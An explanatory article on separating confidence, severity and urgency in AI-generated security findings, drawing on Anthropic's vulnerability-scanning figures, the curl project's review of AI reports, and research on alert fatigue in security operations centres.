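# How an AI security assistant should communicate confidence and severity in suspected flaws

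## What a security finding claims, and why the parts must be kept apart

A security finding is a report that a particular flaw or threat may exist in a computer system. Findings have long come from human researchers and from scanners, which compare code or network traffic with prewritten rules. AI agents now produce them too. An agent reads a company's source code or watches its logs and reports what it suspects to a person, usually under a label such as critical, high, medium or low. One such product is Claude Security, which the AI company Anthropic sells to businesses. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, its findings include a severity label, the location in the code, an explanation of how an attack would work and advice on the fix.

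A red label on a security finding combines three judgments: whether the flaw is real (confidence), how much harm it could do if it is (severity), and how soon the reader must act (urgency). Someone who sees only the label cannot tell which of these made it red. This matters in practice for AI assistants because people who checked AI-found flaws have often rated them lower than the AI did.

### Who receives findings, and what they decide

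A developer who gets findings about code their own company runs has to decide whether to change it. In Claude Security, the developer can fix the flaw or dismiss the finding as a false positive, an accepted risk or a duplicate. Choosing "accepted risk" means agreeing that the finding is true but that the company will live with it, while choosing "false positive" means rejecting the finding as untrue. Either way, the finding will not come back in later scans, so a developer who misreads a badly explained finding and dismisses it may never see it again.

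Maintainers are the people responsible for a piece of software that others use, and many are unpaid volunteers. Strangers send them unsolicited reports about code that may run on millions of machines. Anthropic also uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it notifies maintainers privately and gives them time to publish a fix before the details become public. Maintainers have to work out whether a report is right and whether it justifies dropping other work, then write the fix and warn users.

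A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems. Its analysts work less with code than with events, such as a login from an odd place or a program contacting an unfamiliar server. They decide whether an attack is under way and whether to do something disruptive, such as locking an account. They make these decisions while handling a stream of alerts, most of which are false or harmless. An alert here means any finding or automatic signal shown to a person who is expected to look at it.

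When a mail program warns an ordinary user that a message looks suspicious, the user decides in a few seconds whether to click and usually has no way to check the warning.

### A crafted file name

Suppose an assistant reading the code of a company's web service suspects that a crafted file name in an uploaded archive could make the service write a file outside the intended folder. The assistant has not run anything and does not know who is allowed to upload archives.

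This kind of flaw is called path traversal. An archive, such as a zip file, stores a name for each file inside it, and in a file path two dots mean "go up one folder". If a program unpacks an archive without checking the names, it can write a file whose name begins with "../../" outside the intended folder.

The assistant could make any of three claims. The first is that the code uses the name without an adequate check. The second is that, in the running service, a file would land outside the folder. The third is that somebody could use this to do what the company forbids. Each claim asserts more than the one before it, so its probability can only be the same or lower, and a confidence figure is of little use until the reader knows which claim it belongs to. Reading the code mostly provides evidence about the first claim, and running the service would test the second. The third also depends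 on what the company forbids, and to whom, which the code might not show.

### When a bug is a vulnerability

A bug is a mistake in software, whether or not it harms security. A vulnerability is a bug or weakness that lets someone do what the system's security rules forbid. Official usage is looser. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, and one covers any software mistake that "permits or causes an unintended behavior", which would make nearly every bug a vulnerability.

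The narrower reading matters more in practice because the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities uses it. Each entry in that catalogue, called a CVE record, covers one publicly disclosed vulnerability and has an identifier so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), organisations that issue these identifiers should not count behaviour as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. Under the same rules, many insecure default settings do count, so a vulnerability need not involve a coding mistake. But if an authorised user knowingly changes a well-documented setting to something unsafe, that should not count.

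For the crafted file name, the result of this test depends on who may upload archives, which the assistant doesn't know. If strangers may upload them, writing a file outside the folder gives them a power they should not have. If only administrators may upload them, and they can already write anywhere on the server, the same code has a bug but perhaps no vulnerability. The threat model settles the question, because it is a statement of what a system protects, from whom, and which users and inputs it trusts. Claude Security drafts one from the code, and Anthropic asks its customers to add "what the code can't show": how they deploy the service, who can reach it, and which risks they have accepted.

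### True and false positives, and who judges

A true positive is a finding judged real, and a false positive is one judged not to be. NIST's *False Positive* defines the term in two ways, as an alert that wrongly reports a vulnerability or as harmless activity wrongly classed as malicious. An assistant that reads code mostly makes the first error, while one that watches logs mostly makes the second.

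Whether a security alert counts as a success depends on whether one is judging the detector or counting intruders. Microsoft requires analysts who close an incident in Sentinel, its monitoring product, to choose among five verdicts: true positive, false positive due to bad alert logic, false positive due to bad data, undetermined, and benign positive, which means activity that is suspicious but expected. The standard example of a benign positive, given on Microsoft's help site, is a penetration test, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to test its defences. The detector is right about what happened, but there is no intruder.

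The software's supplier, an outside reviewer or the tool itself may judge a suspected flaw in code. Anthropic's dashboard reports the share of findings that outside security firms confirmed as real, and it counts duplicates and findings marked "won't fix" among the confirmed. This is defensible, because a flaw is real even if it is already known or will not be fixed. A maintainer who wanted to know how many reports had been worth the time would exclude some of these findings and get a lower figure. The dashboard also records severity separately for Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer, which makes disagreement visible. The CVE Program tells the organisations that issue its identifiers that they should agree when a supplier determines that a vulnerability exists, but this rule does not address a supplier who denies a flaw.

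### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a company's systems record 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will catch 0.99 × 20, or about 20, of the malicious events and flag 0.001 × 999,980, or about 1,000, harmless ones. The analyst gets about 1,020 alerts, of which only about 2% are true positives. That percentage is the detector's precision.

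Two in a hundred surprises most people. The base rate, meaning how common the thing is before anyone looks, explains it: harmless events outnumber malicious ones by about 50,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more alerts than all the attacks together. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate (the share of malicious events caught) and *f* for the false alarm rate (the share of harmless events flagged), Bayes' theorem gives

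precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Raising the detection rate *d* from 99% to 100% increases precision only from 1.94% to 1.96%. Cutting the false-alarm rate *f* a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000, increases it to about 66%. Overall accuracy is no guide here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of events correctly, compared with 99.9% for the original detector.

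The argument goes back to Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which worked through almost the same case. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be true. Reaching 66% required a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and with a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the same false alarm rate gave 58%. Several of the systems whose published test results he compared had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than the required rate.

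Axelsson said himself that his inputs were partly guesses. Nobody had good figures for how often intrusions happened, and he found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. He borrowed from studies of operators in power stations and factories, which suggested that most people have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. This is alert fatigue, the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, most of them false or unimportant. Axelsson traces the idea to a 1948 observation that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. The arithmetic does not depend on these guesses, but researchers have been slow to absorb it. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that they still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" false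 alarm rate has to be.

The formula also applies to an assistant that reads code, but the numbers do not carry over. The assistant sorts places in a program where something might be wrong, and nobody knows in advance what share of them are vulnerable. That share is presumably higher in code that no one has reviewed than in a project that experts have reviewed for twenty years, so the same assistant will tend to have lower precision on the well-reviewed project.

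The term "true positive rate" can also mislead, because it is used in two ways. Axelsson uses it for the share of real intrusions that a detector catches. Anthropic's dashboard uses it for the share of reviewed findings that turned out to be real, which is a kind of precision. The true positive rate of the detector in the worked example would be 99% by Axelsson's definition and about 2% by the dashboard's.

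Calibration is a separate property that describes how well stated confidence matches outcomes. When a calibrated assistant gives claims 70% confidence, about 70% of them prove true. An assistant can be perfectly calibrated and still have very low precision. If the detector labeled each of its 1,020 alerts "2% likely", it would be almost exactly calibrated, but the analyst still wouldn't know which 20 to open. A useful assistant has to distinguish likely flaws from unlikely ones as well as be calibrated.

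### One label, three questions

Public warning systems have long rated urgency, severity and certainty separately. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a 2010 standard format for warnings about hazards such as fires and floods, has a compulsory field for each. Each field has its own scale, and the certainty scale defines "likely" as a probability above roughly 50%. In the United States, an imminent-threat alert to mobile phones must meet a minimum on all three scales, so officials can't send one for a catastrophe that is merely possible or for a minor event that is certain. According to the text of the rule reprinted by FindLaw (2025), people must need to act immediately or within the hour, the threat to life or property must be at least significant, and the event must be under way or more likely than not. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, teaches officials the same minimums.

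Security tools have adopted the idea unevenly. ZAP, a scanner for web applications, stores a risk level and a confidence level for each alert. According to ZAP's *Alerts* page, the tool never raises an alert as "confirmed" or "false positive"; a person sets those values, by hand or through a filter. On screen, however, ZAP marks each alert with a single flag whose values run from high to informational and then to "false positive", combining the two scales in what the reader sees. Tenzir's *Detection Finding* documents a shared format for exchanging findings between tools, which also separates confidence from priority. Confidence in this format refers to the accuracy of the rule that produced the finding. That track record is a useful starting point, but it can be well off for a particular case.

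Anthropic's own pages differ on whether each result comes with a confidence rating. In June 2026, the product page *Claude Security* promised ratings for both severity and confidence. The support page of October 2026 lists a severity field but no confidence field. It also lists a passage headed "Why Claude believes it", which covers the attack scenario, its preconditions and the impact. A paragraph of reasons can give a careful reader more information than a number would, but it is harder to sort by, and nobody can check it for calibration.

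Multiplying the probability of a flaw by the harm it would do gives a single number that is reasonable for ranking a long list of findings but a poor guide to what to do next. A 90% chance of a flaw that would cost $10,000 and a 1% chance of one that would cost $900,000 both come to $9,000. It makes sense to repair the likely flaw, but probably to spend an hour finding out whether the unlikely one exists.

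The parts also change for different reasons. If someone runs the upload code from the invented case and a file lands outside the folder, confidence that this can happen rises sharply, but the test gives no information about who is allowed to upload. If the company then reports that anyone on the internet is allowed to, severity rises. On Anthropic's scale, a flaw can be critical only if an attacker can reach it without a login. Urgency also depends on the reader. A developer who can fix the flaw and an analyst who can only watch for attacks may need to take different immediate actions on the same finding, even though its confidence and severity are the same for both.

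## How AI-found flaws fared when people checked them

People who checked AI-found flaws in 2026 mostly agreed that something was wrong in the code, but they disagreed much more often about whether it was a vulnerability and how severe it was. The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic, and the most detailed account from curl, an open-source project that published the results of two scans by Anthropic's models.

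### Project Glasswing's first count

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was withholding the model from general release because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent its use in attacks. The company also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in these projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

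People then checked 1,752 of those 6,202 findings. Six outside security firms did most of the work, and Anthropic's staff did a little. The checkers reproduced each problem and rated its severity afresh. Of the 1,752, they judged 1,587 (90.6%) real and rated 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical.

Both percentages are shares of all 1,752 findings, so neither directly shows how often a real flaw was overrated. Of the 1,587 real flaws, 493 (about 31%) fell to medium or low severity. The other 165 findings were false. A finding in this batch was therefore about three times as likely to be real but overrated as to be false.

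The batch contains only findings that the model had rated high or critical, so it can't show how often the model rates a flaw too low. The 31% is a rough guide to how often reviewers will lower a "high" rating from this model, but it doesn't show that the model overrates flaws in general.

Some of Anthropic's partners checked findings in their own code, where they know the threat model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare's team thought the false positive rate was better than that of human testers, but gives no figure.

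### The dashboard in November

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidates on its public dashboard. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. The valid findings include the duplicates and "won't fix" findings mentioned earlier. Anthropic's examples of "won't fix" findings are bugs in code that is not normally reachable and bugs outside a project's threat model, which many maintainers would not call vulnerabilities. So the 94.2% is closer to the share of reviewed candidates that are real bugs than to the share that are vulnerabilities. Anthropic calls the figure only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches are slow to arrive.

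The firms had also seen only a sixth of the candidates, which are any crashes or hypotheses Claude produces, before anyone triages them. Anthropic prioritizes those that look critical or high in severity, so the other 31,590 presumably include more minor and doubtful ones. Nobody knows what share of the 31,590 would pass review.

For 1,868 findings the dashboard compares Claude's first severity rating with the rating that a firm gave later.

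| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms agreed on 88% of the findings. Claude overrated flaws more often than it underrated them, with ratings higher than the firm's in 169 cases and lower in 56. "Critical" was the least reliable of the common labels. Firms lowered 132 of Claude's 302 critical ratings (44%), mostly by one step, but left 1,079 of its 1,128 high ratings unchanged.

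In the table, 96% of the findings that Claude rated high or critical stayed in that range, compared with 69% of the real ones in May. Newer models may explain some of the improvement, but the way findings were selected for the table probably explains a good deal of it. The table covers only findings on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of flaws that the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports the serious ones first, so a flaw that a firm has just downgraded to medium is less likely to be on the list. Firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, and more than two thirds of those are missing from the table. The firms' ratings would also match Claude's more often if they saw its rating before giving their own.

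Anthropic attributes the remaining gap to each project's severity rules, which the firms consider but Claude does not have when it rates a flaw. One maintainer may call a flaw critical when another would call it low.

### Maintainers gave lower ratings still

In September, VulnCheck compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings for the findings that had both (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way, so maintainers lowered at least 44% of Claude's high and critical ratings to medium or low. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and help with deciding which flaws matter, so it gains if raw AI findings look unreliable, but it took the ratings from Anthropic's public ledger.

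Garrity does not give the number of findings, but the smallest sample that produces both percentages is 117, with 107 high or critical ratings from Claude and 60 from maintainers. The comparison also tends to leave out reports that maintainers rejected, because they usually rate a flaw when they publish a security advisory about it. Including the rejected reports would probably widen the gap.

Part of the gap may come from Claude and the maintainers using different severity scales. In an earlier article, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) complained that the ledger gives a severity label without the factors behind it, such as whether an attacker needs to log in first. Without those factors, an outsider can't tell whether Claude misunderstood a flaw or understood it but used a stricter scale than the maintainer did.

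### VulnCheck's November criticisms

VulnCheck's next review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), was much harsher. It compares 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. Both figures make the comparison unfair. The 37,966 findings are candidates, and Anthropic had told maintainers about only 5,087 vulnerabilities. Maintainers can hardly fix flaws they haven't been told about. The 217 fixes are the entries marked as fixed in the ledger, while the dashboard for the same date shows 629 patches.

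The difference between 217 and 629 probably comes from Anthropic's secrecy rules. The ledger names a project only when the disclosure window for its flaw closes, and all the fixed entries that Garrity counted in September had named projects. Garrity noticed the mismatch that month, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202. By November, VulnCheck had counted 442 CVE records that it could attribute to Anthropic, which is also hard to reconcile with the figure of 217.

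VulnCheck reports 15 new fixes between September and November, but *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) counts 208. On 22 May, the dashboard showed that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities, or 6%. In November the share was 12%. VulnCheck is still right that Anthropic finds flaws much faster than anyone fixes them. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates, and seven in eight of the flaws it had reported still had no known patch.

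In Anthropic's ledger, a "duplicate" is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck counts more than 1,650 of these entries and misreads them as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. Anthropic had already sent out many of the duplicates, so maintainers had to work out that two reports described one bug.

VulnCheck also asks how the true positive rate could rise to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals outnumber fixes. But fixes depend on the maintainers' time, and the rate counts duplicates as valid. A withdrawn entry may be a retraction, a known issue, or a finding whose text somebody edited and entered again. These numbers don't show how many findings were false, but they do suggest that the 6,009 valid findings may represent fewer distinct flaws.

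VulnCheck's last argument is that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. That is consistent with inflated ratings, but also with successful private reporting, which aims to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, with more than twenty billion installations, and few programs have had so much scrutiny. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes in it. On 6 May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of its code, which someone with access to the model had run for him.

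*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI scan report that listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in curl. The word "confirmed" amused Stenberg because only the AI had confirmed them. According to the report's note on method, confirmation meant rereading the source code. After several hours of work, the curl security team concluded that one finding was a low-severity vulnerability, three were shortcomings already described in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug.

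Stenberg counts the three documented shortcomings as false positives. The model seems to have been right about what the code does but wrong to call it a flaw, because curl had already told its users about the behaviour.

The same report also listed about twenty problems as bugs without calling them vulnerabilities. Stenberg found barely any false positives among these and thought the explanations were very good.

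### Forty-five more in November

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the findings to maintainers without human review. A curl maintainer signed the project up. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an automated email arrived early on 5 November, disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl. The scanner rated one of them medium and 44 low. It also listed 23 findings as ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet analysed when he wrote.

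Each of the 45 findings came with a report and a reproducer, which is code that triggers the problem, and many came with a proposed patch. Stenberg filed them one by one over several days so that the team would not receive them all at once. The maintainers accepted five (11%) as vulnerabilities and rated all five low, including one that the scanner had rated medium. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining one was completely wrong. It had the issue backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. While the team was still working through the reports, VulnCheck counted six confirmed vulnerabilities among the 34 published by then, so at least one early verdict seems to have changed.

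Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call the flaws vulnerabilities. In this batch, 80% of the reports turned out to describe ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl earlier in the year.

Some of that difference comes from curl's own standards. The project has gradually raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now treats more of the far-fetched cases as plain bugs, which Stenberg says readers should take into account. It is unknown how many of the 36 would have met the earlier requirements, so the 11% depends on a strict and recent standard as well as on the scanner.

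### How 94% and 11% can both be correct

Of the 45 findings in curl, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard and the 90.6% from May. The 11% figure counts only findings that are vulnerabilities by curl's rules. It leaves out 36 ordinary bugs, which account for nearly all of the gap between it and Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's firms might have rejected some of those 36, since the firms are also supposed to look for vulnerabilities. But unlike curl's count, theirs can include real bugs that a project considers outside its threat model.

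The judges were different too. Anthropic engaged the firms, which work across hundreds of projects. curl's maintainers know what their documentation promises and how people normally use the program, so they can better judge whether a bug matters. But they also have a stake in the decision, because they have to produce a CVE record and an advisory for every vulnerability they accept. In October, Stenberg wrote that he personally aims to decline more reports when the flaw does not hurt any users or existing applications. He has a good reason, since AI models now try combinations of curl's options that hardly anyone would use. Still, the maintainers can't see every application that relies on their library, and some bugs they dismiss could matter in one of them.

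The mix of findings probably matters as much as who judged them. Claude rated about three quarters of the findings in the dashboard's severity table high or critical, but none of the 45 in curl. If a reviewer lowers a high rating by one step, the finding becomes a medium vulnerability and still counts as valid, whereas a low-rated finding lowered by one step is no longer a vulnerability at all. The same one-step overrating therefore has no effect on the 94% but a very large effect on the 11%.

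An early trial of OSS Scanner supports this reading, because it used roughly the same tool on a different mix of projects. Penetration testers assessed 97 findings from 48 projects that the scanner had rated high or critical. According to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. However, Anthropic said at launch that the scanner's reports can overstate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions. curl is also a hard case for any scanner, because so many audits have left few serious flaws to find.

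In all of these checks, the scanners overstated real problems more often than they reported false ones. The outside checkers in May found 165 false findings and 493 real ones with inflated ratings. In November, curl's maintainers rejected four findings as not being bugs and downgraded 36 from "vulnerability" to "bug". When one of these scanners reports a missing check in the code, the check is probably missing. The reader has more reason to doubt that someone could use the gap to do harm and that the harm would be serious.

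Most of this evidence concerns Claude models, but Stenberg sees the same weakness in AI reports generally. He says they are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at choosing a severity. He adds that human reporters are bad at it too, and that researchers almost never understate a problem.

### Fewer invented reports, more work

Until recently maintainers complained mostly about "slop", meaning reports of flaws that an AI had made up. Stenberg wrote in October 2026 that such reports had practically disappeared since the spring. When OSS Scanner launched, Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier appalling. He said those he had received from Anthropic were as good as reports from people and sometimes better.

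Better reports have made the curl team's job harder. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described a team of seven who received three or four reports a week and quickly dismissed most of them. By October 2026 curl had received hundreds within a few months, all involving AI in some way. An accurate report of a trivial bug takes more work than an invented one, because the team has to decide how severe the bug is and then usually fix it, instead of just closing the report. The November scan left curl with 41 problems to deal with, and eleven were still open when Stenberg wrote about it on 18 November.

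The length of the reports adds to the load. Stenberg says that AI reports now run to hundreds of lines even for simple issues, and often explain the same thing several times. In the good ones, a person has written a short first paragraph that explains the problem. He still finds human reports clearly better in this respect. Reproducers are the great improvement, because they used to be hard for reporters to write and an AI can now write one from a prompt or two. Arapov likewise says that an engineer can verify a report right away when it comes with a working exploit. The proposed patches help less. A few in the November batch were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to read the long report and write the fix.

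curl's maintainers took the whole of July off from vulnerability reports and felt the relief within days. From 26 October they asked reporters to file low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people could help to assess them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers a slightly longer window to exploit the minor flaws. The team had considered ignoring low-severity reports altogether but decided that it could not, because a reporter can appeal within the CVE program and somebody else may then issue the identifier.

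Other maintainers are under similar pressure. By May, several had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Patches for high- or critical-severity bugs were taking two weeks on average. Anthropic is short of capacity too. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) names human validation as the bottleneck, with about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws reviewed by October.

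OSS Scanner avoids that bottleneck by leaving the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. curl joined willingly, but after 45 findings that Stenberg considered trivial, he wrote that the project might reconsider if such findings continued.

### A serious flaw from the same scanner

On 15 September, before curl had signed up, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2, a common web protocol. A malicious server could in principle exploit it to run its own code on the uploading machine. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high, as it had only two other flaws since 2021, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg called the report and its reproducer awesome.

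A team that had learned from the other results to set this scanner's reports aside would have missed the September finding. The September report had an advantage over the November batch because a named person sent it individually. But both came from the same service, and the maintainers had to go through the November batch to find out that it contained nothing comparable.

Curl has accepted more findings from the AI company Aisle than from anyone else. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits Aisle's engineers and their AI tools with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, and praises the skilled people behind the tools. So curl's maintainers accept many AI-found vulnerabilities when they think the findings deserve it.

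Aisle's record also shows that a scanner can report nothing while flaws remain. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more problems in curl and that Codex Security, a competing tool from OpenAI, listed none. By the next day Aisle had sent 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) is the company's own account, but curl's team accepted six of the 29 as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity. The serious HTTP/2 flaw was found three weeks after Mythos had run out of problems to report.

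## What security operations centres show about false alarms and fatigue

SOC analysts have been getting too many alerts for decades. Researchers have interviewed them, counted their alerts and run an experiment on the effect of false alarms. This work leaves little doubt that most SOC alerts are unrelated to a successful attack. The evidence that false alarms make analysts miss real attacks is much weaker, and some SOC staff say false positives hardly bother them.

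### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

*99% False Positives*, by the Oxford researchers Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), takes the figure in its title from one lead analyst, who estimated that 99% of the alarms at their SOC were false positives and said the team still had to look at them. The researchers surveyed 20 SOC staff and then interviewed 21, from seven SOCs, five of them British. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Respondents' estimates varied widely. One said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

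The interviewees used "false positive" for both false alarms and "benign triggers". In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security has happened. In a benign trigger, which Microsoft calls a benign positive, the alert is correct but the organisation has a known, accepted reason for it. One example was a rule that reports outdated versions of Java. The rule is right every time, but many companies knowingly run old versions, so it produces many alerts that nobody acts on.

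Some cases are hard to classify. One SOC had a customer that sold furniture, apparently including a fold-down "drop table". Each sale set off a rule against database attacks, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. The rule had matched the words it was written to detect, but nothing relevant to security had happened.

Alahmadi and colleagues say most of the 99% were benign triggers, but they did not count them. Their main support is an incident responder at a different SOC, who said from experience that benign triggers were usually very common. If the responder is right, better detectors would remove only a small part of the noise, because a detector can't account for a company's decision to keep an old version of Java unless somebody has given it that information.

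From the interviewees' complaints the researchers derived five properties that an alarm should have:

- Reliable: it rests on specific evidence that does not go out of date quickly. Analysts distrusted rules that look for particular internet addresses, because attackers change them.
- Explainable: it gives the reason it went off. Some commercial tools offered one generic sentence and kept their logic secret, and the incident responder said he could not respect such alarms.
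- Analytical: it helps with the questions an analyst asks next, such as whether the activity is still going on.
- Contextual: it takes account of the organisation. One team spent time investigating heavy traffic to another company before learning that their customer had just bought it.
- Transferable: people can adapt it to each organisation's network and habits.

The list describes the properties that well-informed participants want alarms to have. The study did not compare alarms that had these properties with alarms that lacked them, and its sample was small, not random and mostly from the security industry.

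### Counting the alerts in one SOC

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the count that the Oxford interviews lack. The researchers worked with the nine-person SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The SOC's network monitoring tool produced 115.6 million alerts over 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022, or about 87,000 a day. The researchers worked out the causes of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022.

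| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

About one alert in 13,000 belonged to a successful attack. Nearly half of the alerts were benign triggers, and the true share may be higher because the researchers counted only alerts with clear evidence of a harmless cause. These findings broadly support what the Oxford interviewees said.

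The "benign" category is mixed, though. About 2.6 million of its alerts reported failures in the logging system, not attacks. Another 2.7 million came from outside firms that the SOC had hired to test its defences, mostly during a few months in early 2022 when many organisations were checking for a flaw in a program called Log4j. These two causes account for up to three quarters of the benign triggers. An assistant could learn a few such causes once and then stop reporting the alerts they trigger.

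The 0.01% figure is based on three attacks and depends heavily on one of them, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Without that attack, the share would have been about 86 times smaller.

The attack shows that a large number of alerts may not bring a quick response. At 03:42 one day in November 2021, somebody got into a database server through an account that had no password, which set off no alert. Two minutes later the server began scanning other machines, which set off the first of 1,100 alerts about it. Machines on this network averaged 0.14 alerts each in a typical four-hour period. An analyst noticed the problem and cut the server off at 07:11. The SOC works around the clock but has fewer people on duty at night, and across 20 years of incident reports it discovered attacks most often between 8 and 10 in the morning. The response was probably delayed because nobody had looked at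 the alerts yet.

Fewer false alarms would not have helped with every attack. Of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, the monitoring tool led to the discovery of seven, users noticed two, and other people or tools caught two. The tool monitors only network traffic, so it did poorly when an attacker used a stolen password and quietly took a few files.

Staff cannot have examined most of the alerts individually. From 2020, a system that automatically blocked suspicious addresses dealt with about 45% of the alerts, but nearly 13,800 a day remained, or more than 1,500 for each member of staff. A SOC on this scale depends on filters and summaries, which can lose information. When an attacker scanned 200 machines, the monitoring tool combined the scans into one alert and discarded the list of targets. The researchers had to reconstruct such lists from connection logs, which the SOC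 keeps for only two years.

Yang and colleagues warn that their results come from a single SOC with an unusually open network, since researchers all over the world log in to its computers. A company behind a strict firewall would probably see a different mix.

### How SOCs keep the noise bearable

SOC staff can reduce the number of alerts by changing or switching off detection rules. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people who write or manage such rules at nine organisations. All 17 mentioned the number of alerts a rule sets off when asked what makes it good in use, and 16 mentioned false positives. Only three mentioned missed attacks as a main concern.

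This is understandable, because staff see every false alarm but may never learn about an attack they missed. It can also lead to odd tests. One security company tries out new rules on its biggest customers' traffic and takes it as a good sign if a rule raises no alerts, even though a rule that could never detect anything would also pass.

The interviewees accepted more false alarms when the threat was serious. One would tolerate a 50% false positive rate for a rule that caught truly malicious behaviour early. But when a rule bought by that interviewee's company began to treat an outdated file-sharing protocol as malicious, the flood of alerts "broke everything", because many customers still used the protocol legitimately. Another team said they would switch off a rule that kept them awake at night.

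SOCs also seem to match the number of alerts to the number of people. One interviewee said the analysts could handle around 300 alerts a day, almost exactly the number they received. Vermeer and colleagues argue that extra rules could make such a SOC less secure by overburdening its analysts. An AI assistant that adds 50 accurate but trivial findings a day would have the same effect, unless it also reduces the analysts' other work.

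### SOCs that do not mind false positives

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed eight SOC analysts and ten managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. According to the paper's detailed results, 15 of the 18 said false positives were not a major problem, while one analyst and two managers disagreed. The introduction, however, says that none of the interviewees considered them a major problem.

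Far more of them complained that they did not know what was on their own networks, including 71% of the analysts who discussed it and 60% of the managers. Malfunctioning tools and vague reports were also more common complaints than false positives. Analysts mentioned false positives even less often than managers did, which suggests that managers were not playing down the problem.

Alahmadi and colleagues, who set out partly to explain this result, argue that analysts do not think of benign triggers as errors by the tool. That is probably part of the explanation. Another part may be that all of Kokulu's interviewees adjusted their rules by hand whenever they met false positives. One manager said he could eliminate false positives completely, but would then miss some real attacks.

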